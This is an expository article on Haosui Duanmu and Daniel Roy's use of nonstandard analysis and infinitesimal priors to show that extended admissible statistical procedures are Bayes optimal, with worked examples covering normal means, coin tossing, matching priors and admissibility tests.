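# Haosui Duanmu and Daniel M. Roy on nonstandard analysis in statistical decision theory

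## Why do frequentist and Bayesian optimality come apart in infinite problems?

Haosui Duanmu and Daniel M. Roy, working at the University of Toronto, proved that a frequentist and a Bayesian standard for statistical procedures coincide in every decision problem, provided that the Bayesian may use infinitesimal probabilities, which are positive but smaller than every positive real number. The frequentist standard treats the unknown state of the world as fixed and compares procedures state by state, while the Bayesian standard puts a probability distribution on the possible states and compares averages. Earlier theorems had connected the two standards only under technical conditions. The result appeared in a 2016 preprint, *On extended admissible procedures and their nonstandard Bayes risk*, then in Duanmu's doctoral thesis, *Applications of Nonstandard Analysis to Markov Processes and Statistical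 Decision Theory* (2018), and in the *Annals of Statistics* in 2021 under the preprint's title. With the logician David Schrittesser, Duanmu and Roy also wrote *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021), a preprint on a stricter frequentist standard, and *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis* (2022), a preprint on worst-case performance. They wrote another paper with Aaron Smith, published in *Biometrika* in 2023, on priors that give Bayesian intervals the right frequentist coverage.

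### Decision problems and standards of optimality

Abraham Wald founded statistical decision theory in 1939, when he noticed that estimation and hypothesis testing are cases of one general problem. Schrittesser (2022), in *Nonstandard analysis and statistical decision theory*, presents the problem as a game. Nature picks a parameter θ, the unknown state of the world, from a parameter space Θ. The parameter fixes a probability distribution P_θ for the data x. The statistician sees x but not θ, takes an action a, and suffers a loss ℓ(θ, a), which is zero or positive. A procedure δ is a rule that turns data into an action or, if it is randomized, into a probability distribution over actions. Its risk is the expected loss when θ is the true parameter:

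r(θ, δ) = ∫ [ ∫ ℓ(θ, a) δ(x, da) ] P_θ(dx).

Duanmu and Roy consider only procedures whose risk is finite at every parameter.

One procedure often has lower risk than another at some parameters and higher risk at others, so risk alone does not rank them. A procedure *dominates* another if its risk is no higher at any parameter and lower at one or more, and a procedure is *admissible* if no available procedure dominates it. Admissibility is a weak requirement, because even an estimator of a normal mean that ignores the data and always answers 7 is admissible. It has zero risk when the true mean is 7, and another estimator could match that only by always answering 7 as well, so nothing dominates it.

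*Extended admissibility* is weaker still. A procedure is extended admissible if no available procedure beats it by at least a fixed positive amount at every parameter. Some problems have no such procedure. For example, if there is a single parameter, the actions are the numbers a with 0 < a ≤ 1, and the loss is a, then halving any action reduces the loss by a/2. A *complete class* is a set of procedures such that every procedure outside it is dominated by some member, so a statistician can confine the search to it. An *essentially complete class* need only contain, for each procedure outside it, one whose risk is no higher at any parameter.

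A *prior* π is a probability distribution over Θ. Averaging the risk over it gives the *Bayes risk*, r(π, δ) = ∫ r(θ, δ) π(dθ). A *Bayes procedure* has the lowest possible Bayes risk under some prior. A *minimax procedure* has the lowest possible worst-case risk, which is defined without a prior. Bayes procedures are always extended admissible, because another procedure that was better by ε at every parameter would also be better by ε on average. Minimax procedures are extended admissible too, because such a procedure would have a lower worst-case risk. The converse question for Bayes procedures, whether every extended admissible procedure is Bayes under some prior, is harder.

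### Two parameters and a separating line

When Θ is finite, the prior always exists, and a problem with two parameters shows why. Suppose four procedures are available and the prior puts weight p on θ₁ and 1 − p on θ₂.

| Procedure | Risk at θ₁ | Risk at θ₂ | Bayes risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 4(1 − p) |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 4p |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 |

B dominates D. B is Bayes when 4(1 − p) and 4p are both at least 1, that is, when p is from 1/4 to 3/4. Above 3/4 the Bayes procedure is A, and below 1/4 it is C. B is also minimax, with a worst case of 1.

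Each procedure can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its two risks. Because the statistician may randomize, every point on a segment between two available points is also available, so the four procedures generate a solid quadrilateral. Duanmu bases the proof on this picture in the slides of a talk, *On Extended Admissible Decision Procedures and Their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2021). Any procedure better than B at both parameters would lie in the quadrant below and to the left of (1, 1), which the quadrilateral does not meet. Both sets are convex (they contain the segment between any two of their points), and some line always separates two convex sets that do not meet.

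The line has an equation w₁x + w₂y = c, with w₁x + w₂y at most c on the quadrant and at least c on the quadrilateral. Neither weight can be negative, because the quadrant extends without limit to the left and downward, and a negative weight would make w₁x + w₂y arbitrarily large there. Dividing the weights by their sum therefore gives nonnegative numbers p and 1 − p, which form a prior. The Bayes risk of the procedure at (x, y) is px + (1 − p)y, so no available procedure has a lower Bayes risk than B. The lines through (1, 1) that separate the two sets have slopes from −1/3 to −3, corresponding to values of p from 1/4 to 3/4.

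The argument needs randomization. If B were removed and mixing were not allowed, nothing would dominate D, yet D would not be optimal under any prior, because for every p either A or C has a Bayes risk of at most 2. Tossing a fair coin to choose between A and C gives a mixture with risk (2, 2), which dominates D.

The same reasoning works with n parameters, where the line becomes a hyperplane in n dimensions. So if the parameter space is finite and the set of procedures is convex, a procedure is extended admissible if and only if it is Bayes. Admissibility is a slightly stronger condition. A fifth procedure with risks (0, 5) would be Bayes under the prior that puts all its weight on θ₁, and so extended admissible, but it would be inadmissible because A dominates it. A Bayes procedure is always admissible if its prior gives positive weight to every parameter.

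### A normal mean

The correspondence fails even in one of the simplest infinite problems, estimating the unknown mean θ of a normal distribution with variance 1 from a single observation x. The loss for an estimate a is the squared error (θ − a)². The obvious estimate is x itself. It is admissible, and its risk is the variance of x, which is 1 at every θ.

To see how close it comes to being Bayes, compare it with estimates of the form cx, which shrink the observation toward zero. The risk of cx is c² + (1 − c)²θ². Under a normal prior with mean 0 and variance k², the average of θ² is k², so the Bayes risk is c² + (1 − c)²k². The minimum falls at c = k²/(k² + 1), and no other estimator, of this form or not, does better under that prior. The lowest Bayes risk is therefore k²/(k² + 1), whereas x has Bayes risk 1. The excess is

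1 − k²/(k² + 1) = 1/(k² + 1).

This is one half for k = 1, about 0.01 for k = 10, and about one millionth for k = 1,000, but it is never zero.

Priors of other shapes do no better. Under squared error the Bayes estimate is unique, as Duanmu and Roy use in a related example, and it is the posterior mean E[θ | x], the average of θ given the data. For x to be Bayes, some prior would have to satisfy E[θ | x] = x for essentially every x. Let m(x) be the density of the observation when θ follows the prior. Differentiating the normal density under the integral gives

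m′(x) = m(x) · (E[θ | x] − x).

If the posterior mean always equaled x, the derivative would be zero everywhere and m would be constant. A constant density on the whole line cannot have total probability 1, so no proper prior makes x a Bayes estimator.

The sequence of normal priors has no usable limit either. The prior with standard deviation k gives the interval from −10 to 10 a probability below 8/k, and the same thing happens to every bounded interval as k grows. A limiting distribution would have to give probability zero to each interval between consecutive whole numbers and probability one to their union. Ordinary probability forbids this, because it requires probabilities to add up over countably many disjoint sets. (Finitely additive priors drop the requirement.)

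### The classical repairs

Statisticians have tried to restore the link in several ways, which Duanmu and Roy survey along with the conditions that each one needs.

In 1947, Wald assumed compactness, which prevents a sequence of parameters from going to infinity or approaching a missing boundary point. Suppose the parameters, actions and procedures all form compact spaces in a strong sense, where two parameters are close only if every procedure has nearly the same risk at both. If the data also have strictly positive densities, then every extended admissible procedure is Bayes. Estimating a normal mean under squared error does not meet these conditions. James Berger's later version requires compact sets of parameters and actions in Euclidean space, continuous risk functions, a loss continuous in the action and jointly continuous densities. Under those conditions, the Bayes procedures form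 a complete class.

In 1949 Wald instead relaxed the definition of a Bayes procedure. A procedure is *extended Bayes* if, for every ε > 0, its Bayes risk under some prior is within ε of the minimum, as it is for x under the normal priors. These procedures form an essentially complete class if the space of procedures is compact in a topology that makes risk lower semicontinuous, so that risk cannot jump upward in the limit.

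Wald, Lucien Le Cam and Lawrence Brown also studied limits of Bayes procedures. In Brown's result, every admissible procedure is the limit, at almost every data point, of Bayes procedures under priors on finitely many parameters. The result requires strictly positive densities, a closed convex set of actions in Euclidean space, and a loss that is strictly convex and grows without bound. The converse is false. Charles Stein showed that the usual estimate of a normal mean in three or more dimensions is inadmissible, even though it is a limit of Bayes procedures.

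Another repair is to allow *improper priors*, which are measures with infinite total mass used in Bayes' rule as if they were probabilities. If the prior is length on the real line, the function m above is constant and the posterior mean is x. Jerome Sacks observed this in a 1963 paper, asked whether every limit of Bayes estimators is Bayes under some such measure, and called estimators of this kind *generalized Bayes*. Sacks, Mervyn Stone, Brown, and Berger with C. Srinivasan proved in increasing generality that, under further conditions on the loss, every admissible estimator is generalized Bayes in exponential families, a class of models that includes the normal with known variance. The converse fails here too, because an improper prior can produce a procedure whose risk exceeds another's by a fixed amount at every parameter value.

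These results cover many textbook problems but do much less for nonparametric ones, in which the unknown is a whole distribution or function. For example, if θ may be any distribution on the real line, the possible distributions do not all have densities with respect to a single measure, and most of the theorems above do not apply. Duanmu and colleagues write that the general question seems to have been "abandoned mostly out of exhaustion".

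### Hyperreal numbers and hyperfinite sets

Duanmu and Roy keep the definition of Bayes risk but enlarge the number system. They use nonstandard analysis, which Abraham Robinson developed between 1957 and 1965. The *hyperreal numbers*, written \*ℝ, contain the real numbers together with infinitesimal and infinite ones. They can be built from infinite sequences of real numbers by treating two sequences as the same number if they agree at "most" positions. A device from logic called an ultrafilter determines which sets of positions count as most. A constant sequence stands for an ordinary real number. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … stands for a positive infinitesimal, because for each n all but finitely many of its terms are below 1/n. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … stands for an infinite number.

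Every ordinary object has a counterpart in the enlarged universe, called its *nonstandard extension* and written with a star. The extension \*ℕ of the natural numbers contains both the ordinary natural numbers and infinite ones. The extension of the squaring function maps an infinitesimal ε to ε², which is even smaller.

*Transfer* is the principle that a first-order statement, one whose "for all" and "there exists" range over the members of specified sets, holds for ordinary objects if and only if it holds for their extensions. For example, every nonzero real number has a reciprocal, so every nonzero hyperreal has one too, and the reciprocal of a positive infinitesimal is infinite. In the normal mean problem, the observation x has excess Bayes risk 1/(k² + 1) under the normal prior with variance k², for every positive k. By transfer, the formula also holds for an infinite K, where the excess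 1/(K² + 1) is positive but infinitesimal. The normal prior with variance K² therefore makes x Bayes optimal up to an infinitesimal, which no ordinary prior can do. The 2021 theorem's definition of Bayes optimality allows this infinitesimal excess.

Every finite hyperreal, meaning one that lies between two real numbers, can be rounded to the only real number infinitely close to it, called its *standard part*. The standard part of 3 + ε is 3, and that of K²/(K² + 1) is 1. Infinite hyperreals have no real standard part. A point in the extension of a set can also have a standard part outside the set. For example, ε belongs to the extension of the open interval (0, 1), but its standard part, 0, is not in (0, 1). This cannot happen with the closed interval [0, 1], because it is compact.

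Transfer needs care when a statement is about sets. Every nonempty set of real numbers with an upper bound has a least upper bound, but the transferred statement covers only the *internal* sets of hyperreals, which are the members of the extension of the collection of all sets of reals. The interval from 0 to ε is internal, but Duanmu shows in his thesis that the collection of all infinitesimals is not. This collection has upper bounds, such as 1, but no least one. A least upper bound b would have to be positive. If b were infinitesimal, 2b would be a larger infinitesimal, so b would not be an upper bound. If b were not infinitesimal, b/2 would be a smaller upper bound.

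*Saturation* is a principle for proving that objects exist. If every finite part of a collection of internal conditions can be satisfied, then a single object satisfies the whole collection, provided the collection is not too large for the chosen extension. For example, some real number satisfies any finite number of the conditions 0 < y < 1/n, where n is a natural number. By saturation, some hyperreal satisfies all of them and is therefore an infinitesimal.

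A *hyperfinite set* is an internal set in internal one-to-one correspondence with {0, 1, …, N − 1} for some N in \*ℕ. If N is infinite, so is the set, but every transferred statement about finite sets still holds for it. Duanmu gives the grid {1/N, 2/N, …, 1} as an example. It has a smallest and a largest member, and if each point has probability 1/N, the probabilities sum to exactly 1. Every real number in [0, 1] is infinitely close to a point in the grid, but not every one is in the grid. For example, √2/2 is not, because by transfer no ratio of two members of \*ℕ equals an irrational number.

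Schrittesser uses saturation to prove that some hyperfinite set contains every real number. For each real number x, the proof imposes the condition that Y is a hyperfinite set of hyperreals containing x. Any finite collection of these conditions involves only finitely many real numbers, and the set of those numbers satisfies them. By saturation, a single hyperfinite Y satisfies all the conditions, so it contains all of ℝ. Y also has a largest member, which must be infinite. The same proof encloses any parameter space Θ in a hyperfinite set with some number N of members. The risks of a procedure at those members then form a list of N coordinates, and the theorem about separating convex sets transfers to such lists.

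## Which procedures are optimal for a prior that allows infinitesimals?

In an infinite problem, a procedure can be extended admissible without being Bayes under any ordinary prior, as the normal mean problem showed. Duanmu and Roy proved that such a procedure is always optimal, up to an infinitesimal, under a *nonstandard prior*. This is an internal probability distribution Π over \*Θ, the extension of the parameter space. A procedure δ is *nonstandard Bayes* among a class C of procedures if, under some nonstandard prior, its Bayes risk is at most infinitesimally above that of every rival in C:

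\*r(Π, \*δ) ≤ \*r(Π, \*δ′) + an infinitesimal, for every δ′ in C.

The main result of the 2021 paper, Theorem 5.18, is that a procedure is extended admissible among C if and only if it is nonstandard Bayes among C.

The theorem requires only that every procedure have finite risk at every parameter, and that C either be convex or contain, for every mixture of its members, a procedure whose risk is no higher than the mixture's at any parameter. The class of all randomized procedures is convex. The nonrandomized procedures usually satisfy the second condition too if the actions form a convex set and the loss is convex in the action, because replacing a random action by its mean then never raises the expected loss. The theorem doesn't require densities, a topology on the parameters or a bound on the loss.

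### The proof

Suppose δ₀ is extended admissible among C. The proof repeats the two-parameter argument in a space with a hyperfinite number of dimensions.

Let T = {t₁, …, t_J} be a hyperfinite set that contains Θ. The risk vector of a procedure δ is (\*r(t₁, \*δ), …, \*r(t_J, \*δ)).

Now fix a natural number n and finitely many rivals δ₁, …, δ_m from C. Let S be the set of risk vectors of their mixtures, allowing hyperreal weights. Let Q be the set of vectors that lie below the risk vector of δ₀ by at least 1/n in every coordinate. Both sets are internal and convex, and they do not meet. If a mixture with weights p₁, …, p_m had its risk vector in Q, then every ordinary parameter θ would satisfy

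p₁r(θ, δ₁) + … + p_m r(θ, δ_m) ≤ r(θ, δ₀) − 1/n.

Rounding each weight to its standard part gives ordinary weights that still sum to 1. Because the risks are finite, the rounding changes the left side only by an infinitesimal. Both sides are then real, and one real number cannot exceed another by a positive infinitesimal, so the inequality still holds. The rounded mixture would therefore have risk at least 1/n below that of δ₀ at every parameter. Some member of C would too, which contradicts the extended admissibility of δ₀.

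The transferred theorem on separating convex sets gives a nonzero internal vector w for which w₁x₁ + … + w_Jx_J is never larger at a point of Q than at a point of S. As in the two-parameter case, no coordinate of w can be negative, so dividing w by the sum of its coordinates gives a nonstandard prior on T. Under this prior, the Bayes risk of δ₀ is at most 1/n above that of each of the m rivals.

So far the prior depends on n and on the chosen rivals. To remove this dependence, consider the following condition on a prior Π on T, for each n and each δ in C:

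\*r(Π, \*δ₀) ≤ \*r(Π, \*δ) + 1/n.

Any finite set of these conditions involves finitely many rivals and a largest n, so a prior of the kind just described satisfies all of them. If the chosen extension is saturated enough for the number of procedures in C, then by saturation a single prior satisfies every condition. Under that prior, the Bayes risk of δ₀ exceeds any rival's by at most 1/n for every natural number n, and hence by at most an infinitesimal.

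To prove the converse, suppose that δ₀ is nonstandard Bayes under Π but that some δ in C beats it by at least a real number ε > 0 at every parameter. By transfer, \*δ beats \*δ₀ by at least ε at every point of \*Θ, and so on average under Π. Since ε is larger than every infinitesimal, this contradicts the assumption that δ₀ is nonstandard Bayes under Π.

The proof works for any hyperfinite T that contains Θ, so the prior can always be a hyperfinite list of probabilities, even if Θ is a space of functions. Saturation shows that the prior exists but gives no formula for it.

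### Ordinary and internal rivals

The definition differs from Wald's older notion of an extended Bayes procedure because it compares δ only with ordinary procedures. Duanmu and Roy show that a procedure is extended Bayes if and only if, under some nonstandard prior, its Bayes risk exceeds that of every internal procedure in the extension of C by at most an infinitesimal.

A procedure can be extended admissible and nonstandard Bayes without being extended Bayes. Suppose that θ is an unknown natural number and there are no data. The statistician either names a number, losing 0 if it is at least θ and 1 if it is smaller, or passes and always loses 1. Passing is extended admissible, because the probability that any given randomized answer is less than θ approaches 1 as θ grows. It is not extended Bayes, because under an ordinary prior a large enough answer is almost certain to be at least θ,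 which makes passing worse by almost 1. Now suppose the prior puts all its probability on an infinite K in \*ℕ. Any ordinary answer, even a randomized one, is less than K with probability infinitesimally close to 1, so passing is nonstandard Bayes. The internal answer K would lose nothing, but it is not an ordinary procedure.

The theorem also does not guarantee that a nonstandard Bayes procedure exists. In the earlier example where the loss is the action a itself, with 0 < a ≤ 1, no procedure is extended admissible, so none is nonstandard Bayes. Duanmu and Roy give a condition that rules this out. Each procedure has a set of amounts ε ≥ 0 by which some other available procedure beats it at every parameter, where ε = 0 stands for ordinary domination. If this set is closed for every procedure, the extended admissible procedures form a complete class, and by the theorem so do the nonstandard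 Bayes procedures. In the example, the set for action a contains every ε from 0 up to a but not a itself, so it is not closed.

### A coin that can always land heads

Duanmu and Roy illustrate the theorem with a procedure that is admissible but not Bayes. A coin lands heads with an unknown probability p, which can be any number in (0, 1] but not 0. The statistician tosses it once and estimates p under squared error. A nonrandomized procedure is a pair (a, b), where a is the estimate after tails and b the estimate after heads. Its risk is

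(1 − p)(p − a)² + p(p − b)².

"Always estimate 0" is the pair (0, 0), with risk p². It is admissible because every other pair (a, b) has higher risk for some p. If a is positive, the risk of (a, b) approaches a² as p approaches 0, while p² approaches 0, so (a, b) is worse for small p. If a = 0 and b is positive, the risk of (a, b) exceeds p² by pb(b − 2p), which is positive when 0 < p < b/2. Randomized estimators cannot dominate (0, 0) either, because squared error is convex.

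However, no ordinary prior makes (0, 0) a Bayes procedure. Since p is never 0, its mean m is positive under any prior. Always estimating 0 has a Bayes risk equal to the mean of p², while always estimating m has a Bayes risk equal to the variance of p, which is lower by m².

A nonstandard prior can put all its probability on a positive infinitesimal ε. The Bayes risk of "always estimate 0" is then ε². No procedure can have a Bayes risk below 0, so ε² is within an infinitesimal of the minimum. Under an ordinary prior concentrated at p = 0.001, the same procedure has a Bayes risk of only one millionth, but the constant estimate 0.001 has a Bayes risk of 0.

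### Improper priors can mislead

The estimator (0, 0) is also the only one with finite integrated risk under the improper prior with density 1/p², which Duanmu and Roy use in the 2017 version of their preprint. This prior has infinite mass near 0. The integrated risk of (0, 0) is the integral of p² · 1/p² from 0 to 1, which is 1.

Improper priors do not always lead to acceptable procedures, though. Consider estimating the standard deviation σ of a normal distribution with unknown mean μ from n observations, where n is at least 2. Let S be the sum of the squared deviations from the sample mean. An estimate v of σ² incurs the loss

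v/σ² − log(v/σ²) − 1,

which is zero if v = σ² and positive otherwise. The improper prior with density 1/σ² in (μ, σ), known as Jeffreys' prior, leads to the estimate S/n when the statistician minimizes the posterior expected loss. With density 1/σ the same calculation gives S/(n − 1).

The two estimates are easy to compare because S/σ² has the same distribution at every parameter, with mean n − 1. The risk of S/m is therefore (n − 1)/m + log m plus a constant that depends only on n. It is smallest at m = n − 1, and using n instead raises it by

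log(n/(n − 1)) − 1/n.

The increase is about 0.19 for two observations and 0.005 for ten, whatever μ and σ are. Divisor n is thus optimal for an improper prior even though divisor n − 1 has lower risk by a fixed amount. Because S/n is not extended admissible, no nonstandard prior makes it nonstandard Bayes.

The estimator with divisor n − 1 is extended Bayes. For each k, restricting the density 1/σ to a suitable region and rescaling it gives a proper prior under which the estimator's excess Bayes risk is at most 2^(−k). By transfer, an infinite K gives a nonstandard prior under which the excess is infinitesimal. Duanmu and Roy also found an extended admissible procedure that does not minimize the posterior expected loss for any improper prior, so neither class contains the other.

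### From nonstandard priors to ordinary ones

When the parameter space Θ is compact, a nonstandard prior Π can yield an ordinary one. Every point of \*Θ then has a standard part in Θ, and moving the probability at each point to its standard part gives the *push-down* of Π. The push-down gives a set F of ordinary parameters the rounded probability of all the points whose standard parts lie in F.

Those points often form a collection that is not internal, such as the collection of all infinitesimals, and Π does not directly assign it a probability. A construction by Peter Loeb extends the rounded probabilities to these collections and makes the probabilities countably additive, as an ordinary prior requires. For example, Duanmu and Roy take an infinite K and give probability 1/K to each point of the grid {1/K, 2/K, …, 1}. The push-down is the uniform distribution on [0, 1].

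Suppose also that every risk function is continuous. The risk of a procedure at a point of \*Θ is then infinitely close to its risk at the standard part of that point. Averaging preserves this closeness, so each procedure's Bayes risk under the push-down is infinitely close to its Bayes risk under Π. If δ₀ is nonstandard Bayes under Π, its Bayes risk under the push-down can exceed another procedure's by at most an infinitesimal. Both risks under the push-down are real numbers, so the excess cannot be positive, and δ₀ is exactly Bayes under the push-down.

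This proves Theorem 6.6 of the 2021 paper, whose statement involves no infinitesimals. The theorem assumes that the parameter space is compact and Hausdorff (any two distinct points have disjoint neighborhoods), that all risk functions are continuous, and that the class of procedures meets the same condition as in Theorem 5.18. Under these assumptions, a procedure is extended admissible if and only if it is Bayes.

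Wald's 1947 theorem and Berger's later version reached similar conclusions but required further conditions on the actions, the loss and the densities. The new theorem requires none of these, although some may still help in practice to show that risk is continuous. Berger's theorem also establishes that the Bayes procedures form a complete class, which the new theorem does not. In the 2017 preprint, Duanmu and Roy prefer to treat completeness separately, and they leave open which of the older conditions completeness needs.

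Compactness and continuity are both needed. In the normal mean problem, the risk functions are continuous but the parameter space, the real line, is not compact. The estimate x is extended admissible there without being Bayes. A normal prior with infinite variance gives every bounded interval an infinitesimal probability, so rounding leaves no probability on the real line.

The coin problem shows what happens without continuity. The parameter space for p, (0, 1], is not compact because it lacks the endpoint 0. Duanmu and Roy therefore label the coins by numbers t in [0, 1], which is compact. The labels 0 and 1 both stand for the coin with p = 1, and every other label t stands for the coin with p = t. The possible coins are the same as before, so "always estimate 0" is still admissible and not Bayes. But its risk is t² for positive t and jumps to 1 at t = 0. The prior on the infinitesimal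 ε pushes down to the label 0, where the procedure has risk 1 instead of ε².

### Matching priors

Extending results from finite sets to compact spaces also helps with interval estimates. A 90% *credible region* contains the parameter with posterior probability 90%. A 90% *confidence set* contains the true parameter in at least 90% of samples, whatever the parameter is. A prior is *matching* if its credible region is also a confidence set of the same level. Ulrich Müller and Andriy Norets showed in 2016 that matching priors exist under very weak conditions when the parameter space is finite. Duanmu, Roy and Smith used nonstandard analysis to extend this result to compact spaces in *Existence of Matching Priors on Compact Spaces* (2020).

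Their theorem concerns a rule that assigns a credible region to every prior and every data point. The region may be random, so that it can have exactly the required posterior probability. A matching prior exists if the parameter space is compact and, for each θ, the probability that the region omits θ is jointly continuous in the data and the prior. Distance between priors is measured by Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one prior into the other. In the proof, the matching prior is a fixed point of a map from priors to priors.

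An example with one toss of a coin can be checked by hand. Let the probability of heads θ be anywhere in [0, 1], and let the prior give probability 1/2 to each of 0.1 and 0.9. The region is [0, 0.9) after tails and (0.1, 1] after heads. After tails, the posterior probability of 0.1 is

(0.5 × 0.9)/(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

The region after tails contains 0.1 but not 0.9, so its posterior probability is 90%. By symmetry, the same holds after heads. The frequentist coverage is at least 90% for every θ. If θ is strictly between 0.1 and 0.9, both regions contain it, so the coverage is 100%. If θ is at most 0.1, only the region after tails contains it, so the coverage is 1 − θ. If θ is at least 0.9, only the region after heads contains it, so the coverage is θ.

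The coverage is exactly 90% at the two points where the prior puts its mass. The average coverage under a prior equals the average posterior probability of the region, which is 90% here, so if the coverage is never below 90%, it cannot exceed 90% on any set with positive prior probability.

The usual credible balls do not meet the continuity condition. A 90% credible ball is the smallest ball around the posterior mean with posterior probability at least 90%. Suppose the posterior spreads probability 1 − c evenly over [−0.1, 0.1] and probability c evenly over [−11, −10] and [10, 11]. Its mean is 0. While c is at most 0.1, the central interval holds enough probability, so the radius is at most 0.1. Once c exceeds 0.1, the ball must reach the outer intervals, so its radius jumps above 10 although the posterior has barely changed. Regions of highest posterior density can jump too.

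Duanmu and colleagues therefore soften the balls, so that points near the edge belong to the region with a probability that falls gradually from 1 to 0. They then average over a narrow range of levels and correct the result to give exactly the required posterior probability. For compact sets in Euclidean space and sufficiently smooth densities that stay away from zero, these regions have a matching prior. They can also be as close as desired to ordinary balls. For any small ε, they can be chosen so that every point they can include lies within ε of the ordinary ball whose level is higher by ε, and every point of the ordinary ball at the original level lies within ε of a point they can include. The one-toss model violates the condition on densities, since the probability of heads can be 0, but a separate argument covers it for levels above 80%.

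One way to look for the prior is to repeat the map from the proof. In the one-toss model, 25 repetitions on a grid of 500 values of θ gave a prior close to the exact two-point solution and coverage of about 94.9%, for a target of 95%. The pattern was less clear with three or more tosses, and Duanmu and colleagues have no general proof that the repetitions converge.

Some frequentist guarantees do not come from a prior. *Bayes with No Shame* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026) compares four standards for prediction and shows that none implies another. A prior can be used to establish only one of them, admissibility. The coverage of conformal prediction sets, for example, comes from ranking a new error among past errors, and it holds if the order of the observations carries no information.

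## What makes a procedure admissible?

Extended admissibility excludes only the procedures that some rival beats by a fixed amount at every parameter. A procedure can pass even though a rival beats it everywhere, if the improvement shrinks toward zero in some direction. The best-known case is estimating a normal mean in three dimensions. The observation x has three independent coordinates with variance 1 and unknown means, which together form the parameter θ. Under squared error the estimate x has risk 3 at every θ. In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein proposed shrinking x toward the origin:

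(1 − 1/‖x‖²) x,

where ‖x‖ is the length of x. The risk of this estimator is 3 − E[1/‖x‖²], which is below 3 at every θ. The saving is 1 when θ is at the origin and about 0.01 when θ is 10 units away, and it approaches zero farther out. The estimate x is therefore inadmissible in three dimensions. It is still extended admissible, because it is minimax, so by Theorem 5.18 it is also nonstandard Bayes. A nonstandard prior can put almost all its probability infinitely far from the origin, where the saving is infinitesimal.

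### Blyth's method

A test for admissibility has to compare the excess Bayes risk with the probability that the prior gives to ordinary parameters. Colin Blyth introduced such a test in 1951. Suppose a rival dominates δ₀ and both have continuous risk functions. Then the rival's risk is lower by at least some ε > 0 throughout a nonempty open set O. Under any prior π that gives δ₀ a finite Bayes risk, the rival's Bayes risk is therefore lower by at least ε · π(O), so the Bayes risk of δ₀ exceeds the minimum by at least that much.

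Blyth's method is to find a sequence of priors π under which the excess Bayes risk of δ₀, divided by π(O), tends to zero for every nonempty open set O. No procedure with a continuous risk function can then dominate δ₀. Schrittesser states a version that also requires the procedures with continuous risk functions to form a complete class, so that no other procedure can dominate δ₀ either. The priors need not have total mass 1.

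*Bayesian Prediction in Gamma Models* (2026) applies the method to an estimator, derived from Jeffreys' prior, for the gamma distribution, which models positive quantities. The estimator is admissible under Kullback–Leibler loss whenever the distribution's shape parameter is above 1. An earlier theorem required the shape parameter to exceed 1 by some fixed margin.

Duanmu and Roy replace the sequence with a single nonstandard prior Π. Their Theorem 8.4 again assumes that the procedures with continuous risk functions form a complete class. Suppose that, under Π, the Bayes risk of δ₀ exceeds that of each ordinary rival in this class by at most e. If e/Π(\*U) is infinitesimal for every open set U around an ordinary parameter, then δ₀ is admissible. It is not enough for e itself to be infinitesimal. The theorem covers every case that the ordinary method covers, because one can take a term with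 an infinite index from a successful sequence of priors and, if necessary, truncate and rescale it to get a suitable Π.

Estimating a normal mean in d dimensions shows how much it matters to compare excess Bayes risk with prior probability. Let Π be the normal prior centered at the origin with infinite standard deviation K in every direction. The excess Bayes risk of the estimator x is d/(K² + 1), or about d/K². Under Π, the probability of the ball of radius 1 around the origin is approximately its volume divided by (2π)^(d/2) K^d.

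| Dimension | Excess Bayes risk | Probability of the unit ball | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/K² | 0.8/K | 1.25/K, infinitesimal |
| 2 | 2/K² | 0.5/K² | 4 |
| 3 | 3/K² | 0.27/K³ | 11K, infinite |

In one dimension, every open interval around an ordinary number has probability at least a positive real multiple of 1/K. The ratio is therefore infinitesimal for every such interval, so x is admissible. In two dimensions the ratio is not infinitesimal, and it grows as the ball shrinks. The test with this prior is inconclusive in two or more dimensions. Stein proved that x is admissible in two dimensions and inadmissible in three or more, so the test could succeed with a different prior in two dimensions, but no prior could make it succeed in three or more.

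For some problems, Duanmu and Roy use a uniqueness argument instead. If all procedures whose Bayes risk under a nonstandard prior is within a given amount of the minimum have the same risk function, those procedures are admissible. The empirical distribution function estimates the probability of a value up to t by the fraction of observations up to t. Duanmu and Roy use this argument with a nonstandard Dirichlet process prior to prove that the function is admissible under an integrated squared error.

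### An exact characterization

In their 2021 preprint with Schrittesser, Duanmu and Roy give a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. A procedure δ₀ is admissible if and only if some nonstandard prior Π has two properties:

- \*r(Π, \*δ₀) ≤ \*r(Π, \*δ) for every ordinary procedure δ in the class;
- Π gives every ordinary parameter a positive weight, which may be infinitesimal.

The theorem requires the class to be convex, as it is when the statistician may randomize, but it does not require a topology on the parameters or continuity of risk. Its inequality is exact, whereas Theorem 5.18 allows an infinitesimal excess.

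Sufficiency is easy to prove when δ₀ has a finite Bayes risk in the hyperreal sense. If δ dominated δ₀, then by transfer \*δ would be no worse at any point of \*Θ. It would also be strictly better at an ordinary parameter with positive weight, so its Bayes risk would be strictly lower.

The preprint's proof of necessity starts from a theorem in David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick's 1954 textbook. If there are finitely many parameters and the available procedures are the mixtures of a finite list, then every admissible procedure is Bayes under a prior with positive weight on every parameter. The earlier separating-line argument gives only nonnegative weights, but here they can all be made positive because the possible risk vectors form a polytope, a solid with finitely many corners and flat faces.

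The next step allows infinitely many parameters but keeps the list of procedures finite. Suppose that δ₀ is admissible and has a different risk function from every mixture of the list. Each mixture then has a higher risk than δ₀ at some parameter, and mixtures with nearly the same weights also have a higher risk at that parameter. The possible weights form a compact set, so finitely many parameters suffice to show that no mixture dominates δ₀. The preprint's lemma does not cover lists whose mixtures include δ₀. Schrittesser covers this case by dividing the mixtures into convex pieces, each with δ₀ at a corner. The argument applies to mixtures of the other corners of each piece, and shifting part of the weight from such a mixture to δ₀ still leaves a higher risk than δ₀ at the same parameter.

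Finally, saturation gives a hyperfinite set of parameters that contains every ordinary parameter and a hyperfinite list of procedures that contains every ordinary procedure. By transfer of the previous step, one can enlarge the parameter set until no mixture of the listed procedures dominates \*δ₀ on it. The transferred version of Blackwell and Girshick's theorem then gives a nonstandard prior with positive weight on every parameter in the set. Under that prior, \*δ₀ is exactly Bayes among the listed procedures, including all the ordinary ones.

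### Two parameters can require an infinitesimal

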